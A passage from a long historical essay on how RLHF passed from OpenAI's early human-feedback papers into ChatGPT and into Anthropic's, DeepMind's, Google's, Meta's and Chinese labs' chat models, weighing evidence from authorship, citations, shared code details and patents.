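Paul Christiano co-wrote all of these papers except the one on WebGPT, but he left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT's launch and isn't in its credits. Long Ouyang and Ryan Lowe worked on summarization, InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Leike is the only 2017 author in the ChatGPT credits. According to Filan's (2023) introduction in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he spent four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and a related proposal, recursive reward modelling, before joining OpenAI in early 2021.

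Leike's alignment team was the direct successor to the summarization group. According to Hilton, the main alignment group at OpenAI at the end of 2020 was the Reflection team, which had seven members, all of whom co-wrote the summarization paper. OpenAI later renamed it the Alignment team. Hilton lists the reinforcement learning team separately, and Manke says Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT.

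The credits seem to reflect this division. Schulman comes first, followed by 11 people in alphabetical order of first name, including Kim, Hilton and Fedus. Ouyang, Lowe and Leike appear much further down. OpenAI doesn't explain the order, but it looks as if Schulman's group built the chat model and the alignment researchers contributed from outside it. Much of their contribution was the existing InstructGPT dataset and a tested procedure for using it.

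The reinforcement learning researchers had been contributing to the alignment work for longer than the author lists show. Schulman wasn't an author of the 2017 paper, but it trained its robots with TRPO, an algorithm he had developed during his doctorate. He was also the lead author of the PPO paper, and he helped the InstructGPT project with infrastructure and training details. He told Manke that he decided to "jump on the bandwagon" of human feedback research around the time GPT-3 finished training, after the safety team had moved on to summarization. From 2022 he co-led the post-training team, which produced models for ChatGPT and the API, according to Stanford HAI's *John Schulman*.

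WebGPT also owed a lot to the alignment researchers. Its acknowledgements thank Beth Barnes and Christiano for suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei for suggesting work on factual errors. Ouyang and Jeff Wu, both from the summarization team, advised on it. Nakano and colleagues say they followed the summarization paper in designing the reward model and using PPO, and Schulman described their method to Chauhan as an adaptation of earlier work on human preferences. The chat assistant therefore wasn't an independent source of the feedback method, since both projects had learned it from the same group, whichever one supplied more of ChatGPT's data.

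### How strong is the case for descent?

The evidence linking InstructGPT to ChatGPT is about as strong as it could be without access to OpenAI's internal records. The reuse of the InstructGPT dataset is very strong evidence that the projects were connected, because an independent team wouldn't have had the data. Shared data doesn't establish a shared algorithm, since FeedME used shared data with a different one, but OpenAI also named the algorithm it used for ChatGPT.

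The connection to the 2017 paper on games and robots is less direct. Neither the launch post nor WebGPT's reference list mentions that paper, and the launch post refers to the summarization paper only on over-optimisation. The best evidence of a connection is Schulman's answer when Manke asked how he got the idea of applying RLHF to ChatGPT. He said papers on the subject had existed for a while, but the first version resembling OpenAI's current practice was "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". He then described the safety team's move from games and robots to summarization, and his own decision to join in.

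Schulman was speaking after ChatGPT had become famous, and Manke had already called RLHF one of its main innovations. Schulman could easily have started the story with his own algorithms, but he credited another team and a first author who had left the company. He didn't claim that OpenAI had invented the idea, and the papers confirm the sequence he described. Together, his answer and the earlier papers make it very likely that ChatGPT's use of a learned reward came from the 2017 work, but they don't show that the decision to build a chatbot came from it.

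OpenAI has disclosed far less about ChatGPT's training than about InstructGPT's. The InstructGPT paper gives the number of prompts at each step, the size of the reward model and the values of β and γ. ChatGPT's launch post doesn't say how many conversations or rankings the team collected, what share of the data came from InstructGPT, how large the reward models were or how many rounds of training there were. It also doesn't say which GPT-3.5 model the team started from, or whether PPO kept the extra term that preserved GPT-3's older skills. The builders didn't provide these details in their interviews either.

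Of the details missing from OpenAI's launch post, the value of β matters most for judging what RLHF did, because the post would be accurate whether PPO changed the supervised model slightly or a great deal.

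## Did other companies get the method from the same source?

Between April 2022 and July 2023, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta each described a chat model trained with RLHF, and each disclosed far more than OpenAI did about ChatGPT. All three drew on OpenAI's earlier papers. Anthropic and DeepMind got the method largely through people who had worked on those papers, while Meta learned it from the papers themselves after ChatGPT came out. Google's LaMDA is the exception because it learned from human ratings without reinforcement learning.

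### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had co-written the 2017 and 2019 papers. Amodei had also co-written the 2020 summarization paper.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described how the new company trained a chat assistant. Eight of the paper's 31 authors had also worked on GPT-3. The list of contributions is stronger evidence than the author list that people brought the method with them, because it credits Amodei with leading the work on reinforcement learning infrastructure and Brown with leading the engineering, including the design of the reinforcement learning systems. Others ran most of the experiments and wrote the PPO code.

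Anthropic hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to chat with a model about anything they liked. At each turn the model offered two replies. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better one. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with a bank robbery, and picked the worse one. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply. The comparisons came in three rounds:

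| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several samples (usually 16), according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced about once a week | 22,000 | none |

Anthropic's largest model had 52 billion parameters. Anthropic began with context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it had just read a prompt containing sample conversations with a good assistant, whereas OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. Anthropic then used a reward model and PPO, as OpenAI did. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's, and the researchers suspected they could have left it out.

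The researchers retrained weekly because, as the policies improved, their answers all began to score highly, and the reward model had been trained on too few excellent answers to tell them apart. For about five weeks they gave their newest models to the crowdworkers, added the resulting comparisons to the data, and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. They then tested two policies based on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only first-round data and the other an even mixture of all three rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy based on the mixture. This supports collecting comparisons from better models, but a third of the mixture came from the second round, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of weekly retraining.

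Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Some early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly blamed their own instructions, which had workers on the harmlessness task always choose the worse reply. The data therefore showed what to avoid but seldom showed a thoughtful way to handle a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

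Crowdworkers preferred the final model's answers to those of professional writers about 56% of the time, though the researchers thought many of the writers' prompts were too easy. RLHF made small models worse at standard language tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests without worked examples and did about as well as before on tests with them. RLHF therefore did not always bring the "alignment tax" seen with InstructGPT.

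The paper also reports a regularity in how reward grows as the policy drifts. For much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. A short argument explains why. Let δ stand for the size of a small change to the policy. The starting model isn't already optimised for reward, so reward rises in proportion to δ. The divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so it starts at a minimum and grows in proportion to δ². Therefore

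gain in reward ∝ √KL.

A policy that has drifted by 16 units should have gained about twice as much as one that has drifted by 4.

Anthropic's paper appeared in April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper and seven months before ChatGPT, so the company wasn't imitating that product. Bai and colleagues say their reinforcement learning follows Stiennon and colleagues, and they thank Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Jacob Hilton and Jeff Wu for comments on a draft. They don't cite the 2017 paper, although two of its authors helped write theirs.

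The link to Anthropic's product is looser. When the company released Claude in March 2023, it described the assistant as based on its research into helpful, honest and harmless AI. The 2022 paper uses the same terms, but shared terms don't establish which algorithm was used, just as the shared name InstructGPT didn't. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which introduced Anthropic's method of replacing human judgements of harm with a model's, is slightly stronger evidence, because the researchers still used RLHF on human comparisons to train the initial helpful model. RLHF probably played some part in training the first Claude, but these papers describe research models, not the product.

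### DeepMind

Half of the 2017 authors worked at DeepMind, but the company may have taken a less direct route from that work to Sparrow, its best-known chat model of 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sparrow two months before ChatGPT came out. None of the three DeepMind authors from 2017 is on the paper, and one of the three, Leike, had moved to OpenAI by then.

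Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language team and co-written its 2019 paper, had moved to DeepMind. He is the last author of the Sparrow paper and one of three people who supervised the project. Glaese and colleagues chose to study dialogue partly to prepare for using conversation to supervise AI systems, including through debate. Their interest in debate, which Irving had hoped to reach through RLHF at OpenAI, suggests that they wanted more than a better chatbot.

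Sparrow started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and could search Google for evidence. Human raters read unfinished conversations and chose the best of several replies to each. They also tried to make the model break a particular rule from a list of 23, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and then recorded whether it had. One kind of reward model learned from the choices, and another estimated the chance that a conversation broke a given rule.

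During reinforcement learning, the researchers put a reply's preference score and its average score on the rules on a common scale, then combined them into a reward. They also trained the policy on conversations in which it generated both the user's and the assistant's turns. They used a KL penalty and A2C, the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues had used for Atari. Using A2C is weak evidence of a connection, since the algorithm came out of DeepMind's own earlier research.

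Raters judged 78% of Sparrow's answers to factual questions plausible and supported by the evidence it showed. People trying to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. These results also depend on reranking, in which the system wrote eight replies and the reward models chose one. Training helped with most rules but not with those against stereotypes, insults, and medical or legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on those rules because they worried about the raters' well-being.

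DeepMind also learned from other companies' papers. In the Sparrow paper, Glaese and colleagues credit Stiennon and colleagues with the cycle of collecting ratings from improved models and training again, and compare their own use of reinforcement learning with Anthropic's. Their paper, like Anthropic's, doesn't cite the 2017 paper, even though DeepMind researchers co-wrote that one. Irving's move and the later publications explain Sparrow better than an unbroken line of work inside DeepMind does.

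### Google

In 2022, Google's main AI research group and DeepMind were separate but had the same parent company. That January, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a family of chat models with up to 137 billion parameters.

Crowdworkers held thousands of conversations with LaMDA. Five other people then judged whether each reply was sensible and, if so, whether it was also specific and interesting. A reply counted as having a quality if at least three of the five said it did. A separate set of ratings covered safety. The researchers fine-tuned LaMDA to predict all these ratings, so the same model could write replies and grade them.

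When a user sent a message, LaMDA wrote several candidate replies and discarded any that looked too unsafe. It then chose the reply with the highest value of

3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the model's estimate that raters would say yes. Suppose one reply has estimates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and another has 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. They score 3.4 and 3.9, so the user sees the second, although the first is more likely to make sense. The researchers also ran the graders over 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, kept the best 800,000 and trained LaMDA to imitate them.

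Much of LaMDA's method has a counterpart at OpenAI. Its grader does the job of a reward model, choosing among candidate replies resembles the final version of WebGPT, and imitating highly rated text resembles FeedME. But raters scored replies one at a time instead of comparing them, and Google trained LaMDA on this feedback without using reinforcement learning, so the method wasn't RLHF. LaMDA's most obvious ancestor is Meena, an earlier Google chatbot that also wrote several replies and ranked them.

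Google launched its ChatGPT competitor, Bard, in March 2023 on a version of LaMDA. Bard's training may have differed from the method in the LaMDA paper, because Google had more than a year to add other steps. Google's technical report on Gemini, published that December, lists RLHF with a reward model. Google could have learned the method from ChatGPT or from Sparrow's developers at DeepMind, which had by then merged with Google's main research group.

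### Meta

Meta also changed its approach after ChatGPT. In September 2022, Glaese and colleagues noted that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, like LaMDA, used no reinforcement learning. Ten months later, Meta released Llama 2-Chat, which was trained with RLHF. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gave the fullest public account of RLHF in a released chat model.

Many of the team at first preferred to have people write example answers, and regarded reinforcement learning as unstable and "somewhat shadowy". The team collected 27,540 of these demonstrations. When they examined 180 examples closely, they found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so they spent more of the annotators' time on comparisons. They eventually collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 22 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries.

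Annotators also said how much better the preferred answer was, on a four-point scale from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". Meta built this into the reward model's penalty for each comparison:

−log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected one − m),

where the margin m is larger when the annotator saw a larger difference. With scores one point apart, a margin of 1 raises the penalty from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart. The team trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The safety score became the reward if the prompt looked risky or if that score fell below 0.15, and otherwise the helpfulness score did.

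The researchers produced five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to the fourth version, they used only rejection sampling: the 70-billion-parameter model wrote many answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate it. Smaller models learned from the large model's selected answers. This is close to FeedME, except that a reward model chose the answers instead of labelers. The third version got worse at writing rhymes, apparently because it had learned only from the second version's samples, so the team began to include the best answers from all earlier versions.

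After the fourth version, Touvron and colleagues added PPO, starting from the model that rejection sampling had produced. They count both stages as reinforcement learning, but only PPO clearly fits the narrow definition of RLHF. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations, which at the reported speed would have taken between 18 and 37 hours for the largest model.

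In a human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, the largest model beat ChatGPT on 36%, tied on 31.5% and lost on the rest. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, so the result covers only part of what people used ChatGPT for.

Meta's method for Llama 2 clearly came from OpenAI's research, although nobody who wrote the Llama 2 paper had worked on the OpenAI papers from 2017, 2019 or 2020. Touvron and colleagues write that their reward-model penalty is consistent with the InstructGPT paper and that their reinforcement learning follows Stiennon and colleagues. They also trained their reward models on comparisons made by people whom competitors had hired, about 166,000 from Anthropic and 190,000 from OpenAI's work on summaries and WebGPT. The team used these public datasets to start training the reward models while Meta was still collecting its own annotations, and kept them in the mixture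 afterwards.

The paper cites Christiano and colleagues only in its review of related work. That review credits Stiennon and colleagues with first demonstrating the method on summaries, although the 2019 paper had already done so.

Meta also had the example of existing products. The introduction to the Llama 2 paper names ChatGPT, Bard and Claude as products that no open model could replace, and says that heavy fine-tuning to match human preferences made them more usable and safer. Meta was trying to close that gap, so it had better reason to try RLHF in 2023 than in 2022, whatever its researchers thought of reinforcement learning.

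Chinese developers started from the same published work. Alibaba's first technical report on its Qwen models, from September 2023, describes supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and PPO. DeepSeek's first report on its general chat models, from January 2024, describes direct preference optimization, a newer technique that trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DeepSeek therefore began by training on human feedback, but did not use RLHF in the narrow sense.

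### How independent were the adoptions?

The four main papers differ in how closely they are tied to OpenAI's work.

| Paper | Authors shared with OpenAI's 2017, 2019 or 2020 papers | Earlier work it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Amodei, Brown | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Glaese and colleagues | Irving | Stiennon and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues, Bai and colleagues |
| Thoppilan and colleagues | none | Google's Meena |
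| Touvron and colleagues | none | Stiennon and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues |

By the end of 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Google and Meta had all reported using RLHF. These count as five separate findings that the method works better than the alternatives only if the companies chose it independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company choosing alone would adopt RLHF with probability 0.8 if it were better and 0.4 if it weren't. One adoption would double the odds that RLHF is better, moving someone who started at 50% to 67%. Five independent adoptions would multiply the odds by 32, moving the same person from 50% to 97%.

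But if the other four would have followed OpenAI either way, their adoptions leave the figure at 67%. The real situation is somewhere in between. Anthropic and Meta both ran their own experiments and could have dropped the method if it had failed. Yet Anthropic's leaders had already seen it succeed at OpenAI, and ChatGPT gave Meta a reason to persist. DeepMind and Google ended up as one organisation, so they shouldn't count twice.

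The same connections strengthen the case for OpenAI's influence. The evidence for each company comes from its own records of a link, such as Irving's move or Meta's use of OpenAI's comparisons. These records lead most directly to the 2020 summarization paper, which all three RLHF papers describe following. The connection to the 2017 paper is mostly through that later work, although Anthropic also had two of the 2017 paper's authors.

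Among the companies that adopted RLHF, Meta had the staff most independent of OpenAI, but it took the method from published papers and part of its data from competitors. Google's LaMDA was more independent. The LaMDA paper cites WebGPT, but describes it as a system that learns to imitate people who answer questions using sources, and doesn't mention its reward model. The LaMDA team had a large chat model, thousands of rated conversations and a grader that could have supplied a reward, but they used the grader to filter and rank replies. They did not arrive at RLHF, though one project can't show what every company would have done without OpenAI's example.

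## What do citations, public code and patents prove?

The case that chat products' use of reinforcement learning from human feedback descends from published research has rested mainly on what researchers and companies said about their own work. Outsiders can count and compare citations, public code and patents without taking anyone's word. Public code is very strong evidence about open software but weak evidence about closed products. Citations help only when someone reads the sentences around them, and OpenAI's patents add almost nothing.

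### The sentences around a citation

Authors may cite a paper because they used its method, to give background, or out of courtesy. Here is how the main documents in this history cite the 2017 paper on games and robots.

| Document | What it cites the 2017 paper for | Kind of citation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first language paper, 2019 | asking people to pick the best output | method used |
| OpenAI's summarization paper, 2020 | a related line of research | courtesy |
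| WebGPT paper, 2021 | no citation | none |
| InstructGPT paper, 2022 | RLHF, together with the 2020 paper | method used |
| Anthropic's assistant paper, 2022 | no citation | none |
| DeepMind's Sparrow paper, 2022 | no citation | none |
| ChatGPT launch post, 2022 | no citation | none |
| GPT-4 report, 2023 | RLHF | method used |
| Llama 2 paper, 2023 | review of earlier work | background |

Anyone who only counted citations would place Meta closer to the 2017 paper than Anthropic, where two of its authors worked.

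The courtesy citation in the 2020 summarization paper also understates the connection. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's announcement of the same research, says the approach "follows directly from our previous work on learning from human feedback". Authors have some reason to emphasise their distance from earlier work in a paper, because reviewers will judge it partly on its novelty, but an announcement isn't peer reviewed.

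The InstructGPT paper separately states that it follows the 2019 and 2020 work, and that statement is better evidence of which version of the method OpenAI used.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report, from March 2023, has no such statement. The company withheld nearly all details of the model's training, but wrote that it had fine-tuned the model with RLHF and cited the 2017 paper. It can't have meant exactly the 2017 procedure, which didn't start from a pretrained model. The citation is good evidence that OpenAI regarded the 2017 paper as the origin of the general idea, but it doesn't show which of the later changes OpenAI kept.

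### Counting citations after ChatGPT

In March 2026, Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranked the 2017 paper 15th among the most influential papers from NeurIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference. Paper Digest bases the ranking on citations in research papers and granted patents. The rank shows that many people cite the paper, but not when they started or why they cite it.

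ChatGPT gave many people a reason to replicate earlier RLHF work. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and tools, replicated OpenAI's 2019 work in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which begins by observing that "RLHF / ChatGPT" had become a popular research topic. Within a year of ChatGPT's launch, the two names were being used almost as one.

In *RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 survey, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues cite the 2017 paper for the method's early success with games and robots, and cite ChatGPT's launch post as evidence that the method has been "immensely successful" with language models. They worked at universities and had no part in building ChatGPT. They knew of the method's connection to ChatGPT from publications, so their survey adds citations that repeat the accepted history without testing it.

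They also credit the 2017 paper with popularising a methodology, then name PPO as that methodology's learning algorithm, although the 2017 team didn't use PPO. A reader tracing how PPO entered RLHF could easily look to the 2017 paper by mistake.

Many weak citations can mislead a reader who counts them as independent evidence. Suppose a reader thinks each of 1,000 later citations is slightly more likely if the 2017 paper led to ChatGPT, with a likelihood ratio of 1.01. Treating them as independent would multiply the odds by 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. But if the citations only repeat a well-known story, the correct ratio for each is very close to 1, and so is the combined ratio for all 1,000. Citations from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 can't be responses to it, but the few written by people who went on to build products are the ones that count as evidence of the paper's influence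 on those products.

### Code that credits its sources

OpenAI released the code behind the 2019 paper as lm-human-preferences, and released summarize-from-feedback with the 2020 paper. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, listed 168 forks (copies other people made to work on) of lm-human-preferences in April 2025. It listed 148 forks of summarize-from-feedback, which OpenAI describes as code to run its models and no longer expects to update.

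Hugging Face maintains TRL, a widely used library for training language models. Hugging Face wrote in its documentation that TRL's PPO code "largely follows the structure" of the 2019 paper, and linked to OpenAI's program. A later Hugging Face guide, *PPO Trainer*, lists both OpenAI collections as references.

Later libraries drew on TRL in turn. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* describes trlX, a library for larger training runs, as inspired by TRL. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, publishes a library called verl. The library's main PPO file has a Hugging Face copyright notice next to ByteDance's own, and a comment marks one function as adapted from TRL.

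This is a documented chain from OpenAI's 2019 program to a Chinese company's training software. But the function ByteDance adapted isn't specific to RLHF. It estimates advantages, which PPO needs whether the reward comes from people or from a game's score. The KL penalty is the best place to look for a link that concerns RLHF itself.

### Details that reveal copying

The 2019 program could adjust β, the weight of the KL penalty, during training. If the policy had drifted further than a chosen target, β went up, and if it had drifted less, β went down. The rule was

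error = KL / target − 1, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + error · n / horizon),

where n is the number of samples since the last adjustment and the horizon controls how fast β changes. For the style tasks, as Hugging Face reports, β started at 0.15 with a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000. Suppose the policy has drifted by 9 units and the program adjusts β every 500 samples. The raw error is 0.5, the limit cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 1% to 0.1515.

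The libraries verl, TorchRL and RL4LMs all use the same limit of 0.2, though the mathematics of RLHF doesn't require it. Another engineer might have picked 0.1 or 0.5, or used no limit. In verl, a comment beside the number cites the 2019 paper. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.llm.utils* gives the exact OpenAI file as the source for the version in TorchRL, a library from Meta. RL4LMs, from the Allen Institute for AI, has no credit beside the limit.

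A smaller difference suggests which source each programmer worked from. Ziegler and colleagues' paper gives the rule with a constant, 0.1, where their program has n / horizon. RL4LMs has the constant, so whoever wrote it probably worked from the paper. In the example above, its version would raise β by 2% instead of 1%. ByteDance's and Meta's versions have n / horizon, so they came from OpenAI's program or a copy of it.

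Other odd details are less reliable evidence, even when they seem to show clearly which source a library followed. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) and the earlier Hugging Face replication both report a mistake in the 2020 paper. The final layer of the reward model begins with small random weights. For a network of width d, the paper gives their spread as 1/(d + 1), while OpenAI's code uses 1/√(d + 1). At a width of 1,280, those are about 0.0008 and 0.028. A library with the smaller number would therefore seem to have followed the paper.

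But the paper's formula may be correct. Statisticians usually describe a normal distribution by its variance, while software usually asks for the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. A variance of 1/(d + 1) is a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1). A programmer who read 1/(d + 1) as the variance would write the same line as OpenAI without having seen OpenAI's code.

The Adam optimizer, which uses feedback to change a network's parameters, is a much better test. OpenAI's 2019 program used the version in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. Most researchers later switched to PyTorch, whose version of Adam adds a small stabilising constant at a different point in the calculation. With the same settings, PyTorch's Adam makes larger changes early in training. When Hugging Face compared the two, the policy trained with PyTorch's version had changed about six times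 as much after two rounds of updates, measured by KL divergence. To match OpenAI's results, the replicators wrote a TensorFlow-style Adam for PyTorch.

Hardly anyone would do that except to reproduce OpenAI's program, so finding it in another company's code would be very strong evidence that the company had drawn on OpenAI's. The same is true of the spacing between random seeds (numbers that start a program's random choices). OpenAI spaced them 100,003 apart for programs running in parallel, but thousands of other spacings would have worked as well.

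### How much outsiders had to guess

The two replications also tested whether published material was enough to rebuild the method. The 2023 project matched OpenAI's learning curves on the style tasks very closely, even though OpenAI had lost or damaged part of its original data and the replicators had to substitute similar text. The replicators failed to reproduce the 2019 summarizer, the model that mostly copied sentences. Training was brittle, and a single run took almost four days.

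Huang and colleagues revisited the 2020 summarization work and documented more than 20 details that a programmer has to get right. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. GPT-3.5, which judged the summaries in place of people, preferred their largest model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Two runs with the smallest model failed in a familiar way. The policies drifted by about 50 and 85 units and earned high rewards, but they wrote long strings of words without spaces, and the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time.

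Huang and colleagues had to guess at several steps in OpenAI's procedure. OpenAI had trained its policy on a million episodes, but the training set had only 116,722 posts, so they assumed that OpenAI had reshuffled and reused the posts. They noticed that the summaries from OpenAI's released model always ended properly and within 48 tokens. They suspected that OpenAI had given a fixed score of −1 to any summary without an end marker, because the 2019 program did something similar to text without a full stop in the right place. TRL's developers now recommend a related method, which subtracts a penalty from the score.

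Outsiders could build a working version of RLHF from papers and code, but it took considerable effort and they had to infer some details. Someone who had worked on the original project could have supplied many of those details from memory. A researcher's move between companies, such as Amodei's to Anthropic or Irving's to DeepMind, is therefore better evidence of how RLHF spread than citations to the same papers.

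### From open libraries to closed products

For an open model, code can settle where the training method came from. If developers publish their training script and it calls TRL's PPO trainer, anyone can follow the credits back to OpenAI's 2019 program. They can also run the script and see whether it produces a similar model.

Anything like this is rarely possible with a closed product. The nearest exception is Doubao, ByteDance's assistant. According to the release notes for the verl library, ByteDance used it to train a preview model connected with Doubao-1.5-pro, released in January 2025. However, the notes highlight the model's results in mathematics, where a program can often check answers without human judgement. The library also offers several alternatives to PPO and an option to keep β fixed, so ByteDance may have trained the model without running either the function from TRL or the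 rule from the 2019 paper.

Meta released both the TorchRL library and Llama 2-Chat, but that doesn't prove it used the library's code to train the model. TorchRL contains OpenAI's rule for adjusting β, but the Llama 2 team reported one fixed β for each model size, so the rule apparently played no part in Llama 2-Chat.

OpenAI has never released the code that trained ChatGPT. Its public repositories show that it had working RLHF code for language by 2019, which nobody disputes. A competitor could copy that code without leaving a public trace. OpenAI released it under the MIT license, which allows commercial use and requires companies to keep the copyright notice in copies they distribute. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers doesn't distribute copies, so it wouldn't have to show the notice publicly.

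The credits in these libraries also go back only as far as the 2019 paper. They are excellent evidence that open RLHF software descends from OpenAI's language work, but they don't connect it to the experiments on games and robots. The evidence for that connection comes from the 2019 paper's account of its method and from who wrote it.

### Patents

Economists use patents' references to scientific papers to measure how knowledge moves from research to industry. Matt Marx and Aaron Fuegi built a widely used public dataset of these references. They matched each reference to a record of a paper and scored their confidence in the match, since patents cite papers in inconsistent formats. Their data also distinguish references that applicants supplied from those that examiners added.

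An examiner's reference in a patent shows only that the examiner thought a paper was relevant. The inventors may never have read it. Applicants' references are better evidence of influence, but US law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier work that they know of, and their lawyers often compile the list. An invention whose patent cites the InstructGPT paper may therefore have drawn on it heavily or not at all.

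Patents also appear late. Patent offices publish applications 18 months after filing, according to *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, a post on the law blog The IPKat. Applicants who seek protection only in the United States can ask the office to keep an application secret until it grants the patent. OpenAI's reputation for relying on trade secrets was out of date by August 2024, according to the post, which counted nine granted US patents. Some had taken only nine or ten months from filing to grant.

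OpenAI's patents cover uses of language models more than ways of training them. *OpenAI Patent List*, compiled by Jonathan Gillham's company Originality.ai, lists the abstracts and inventors of OpenAI's patents and applications up to July 2024. Their subjects include editing text, generating images, writing code and connecting a model to other software. None of the abstracts mentions human feedback, and none of the inventors co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

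A patent's abstract can leave out important parts of the patent. One granted patent, which OpenAI applied for in March 2023, has an abstract about editing text, but The IPKat quotes a claim in it that includes "aligning the language model" through repeated training on outcome metrics and at least one of several kinds of data, including labeled data and demonstration data. Human feedback would fit that wording, but so would supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. The claim doesn't mention comparisons, a reward model or reinforcement learning, so nobody could have used it to tell whether text-davinci-002 used FeedME or RLHF. It also doesn't give OpenAI control over alignment training in general, because a product infringes a claim only if it has every feature listed in the claim, which here includes the text editing.

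The lack of a clear RLHF patent in the list is not evidence that OpenAI's products didn't use RLHF. US law gives inventors one year after publishing an invention to apply for a patent on it. The InstructGPT paper came out in early March 2022, and OpenAI filed the text-editing application in mid-March 2023, too late to claim that paper's method as new. An application filed in February 2023 would have been in time, but the patent office wouldn't normally have published it until August 2024, after the list ends. Even a patent on preference learning from DeepMind or Google would mainly help date that company's own work and wouldn't show where OpenAI got its method.

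### How the records compare

The ratings below concern descent only.

| Record | What it can confirm | What it can rule out | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Moderate: the authors knew a paper, and followed it if they write that they did | Very little, since close descendants sometimes omit the citation | A famous product attracts citations to its supposed sources |
| Public code | Very strong for open software: arbitrary details that match show copying | Independent authorship of the matching lines | A company may publish code that its product never used |
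| Patents | Weak: a company claimed an invention by a certain date | Almost nothing, because of secrecy and delay | Lawyers and examiners add references, and broad claims fit many methods |
| Careers | Moderate: someone on the team already knew the method | The objection that the team had no access to the method | People who change employers may also change subjects |
| Company reports | Strong, if they name both the model and the algorithm | Other algorithms, on the same condition | One product name can cover several training methods, as with text-davinci-002 |
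| Interviews | Strong on motives, decisions and failed attempts, if the speaker led the work | Simple versions of events that leave out rival projects and dead ends | Memories change, and several interviews may repeat one person's story |

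## How much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF?

OpenAI almost certainly trained ChatGPT with RLHF, but the product also had a stronger base model than GPT-3, supervised fine-tuning, conversational training data, and a free public website. Any of these could have mattered more than RLHF. In a 2023 explainer of RLHF, Chip Huyen observed that accounts of ChatGPT's appeal often credited scale or the chat interface and overlooked the technical work on training.

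ChatGPT's "success" can mean its popularity or the quality of its answers. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch, and it seemed to give better answers than earlier models. Free access through a website could explain much of its popularity but not the quality of its answers.

### Habryka and Christiano

In his January 2023 post, Christiano played down RLHF's commercial importance, arguing that imitation worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

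Christiano replied that text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which was not. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users and had made it easy to try. The public also hadn't realised how good language models had become. He also thought supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

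Habryka thought the disagreement probably depended on this last claim. He argued that good example dialogues would be hard to produce and that RLHF gave developers more control over what a model did. In particular, it could stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that examples allow very fine control, but that supervised fine-tuning produces a somewhat worse model than RLHF. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their base models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

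Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing about investment. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was only 2–5% of it, which Christiano could accept. Christiano had complained that giving every important event this much credit would add up to an absurd total, but he later pointed out that independent effects don't simply add. If 100 independent factors each push investment up or down by $10 billion, their combined effect is typically √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion.

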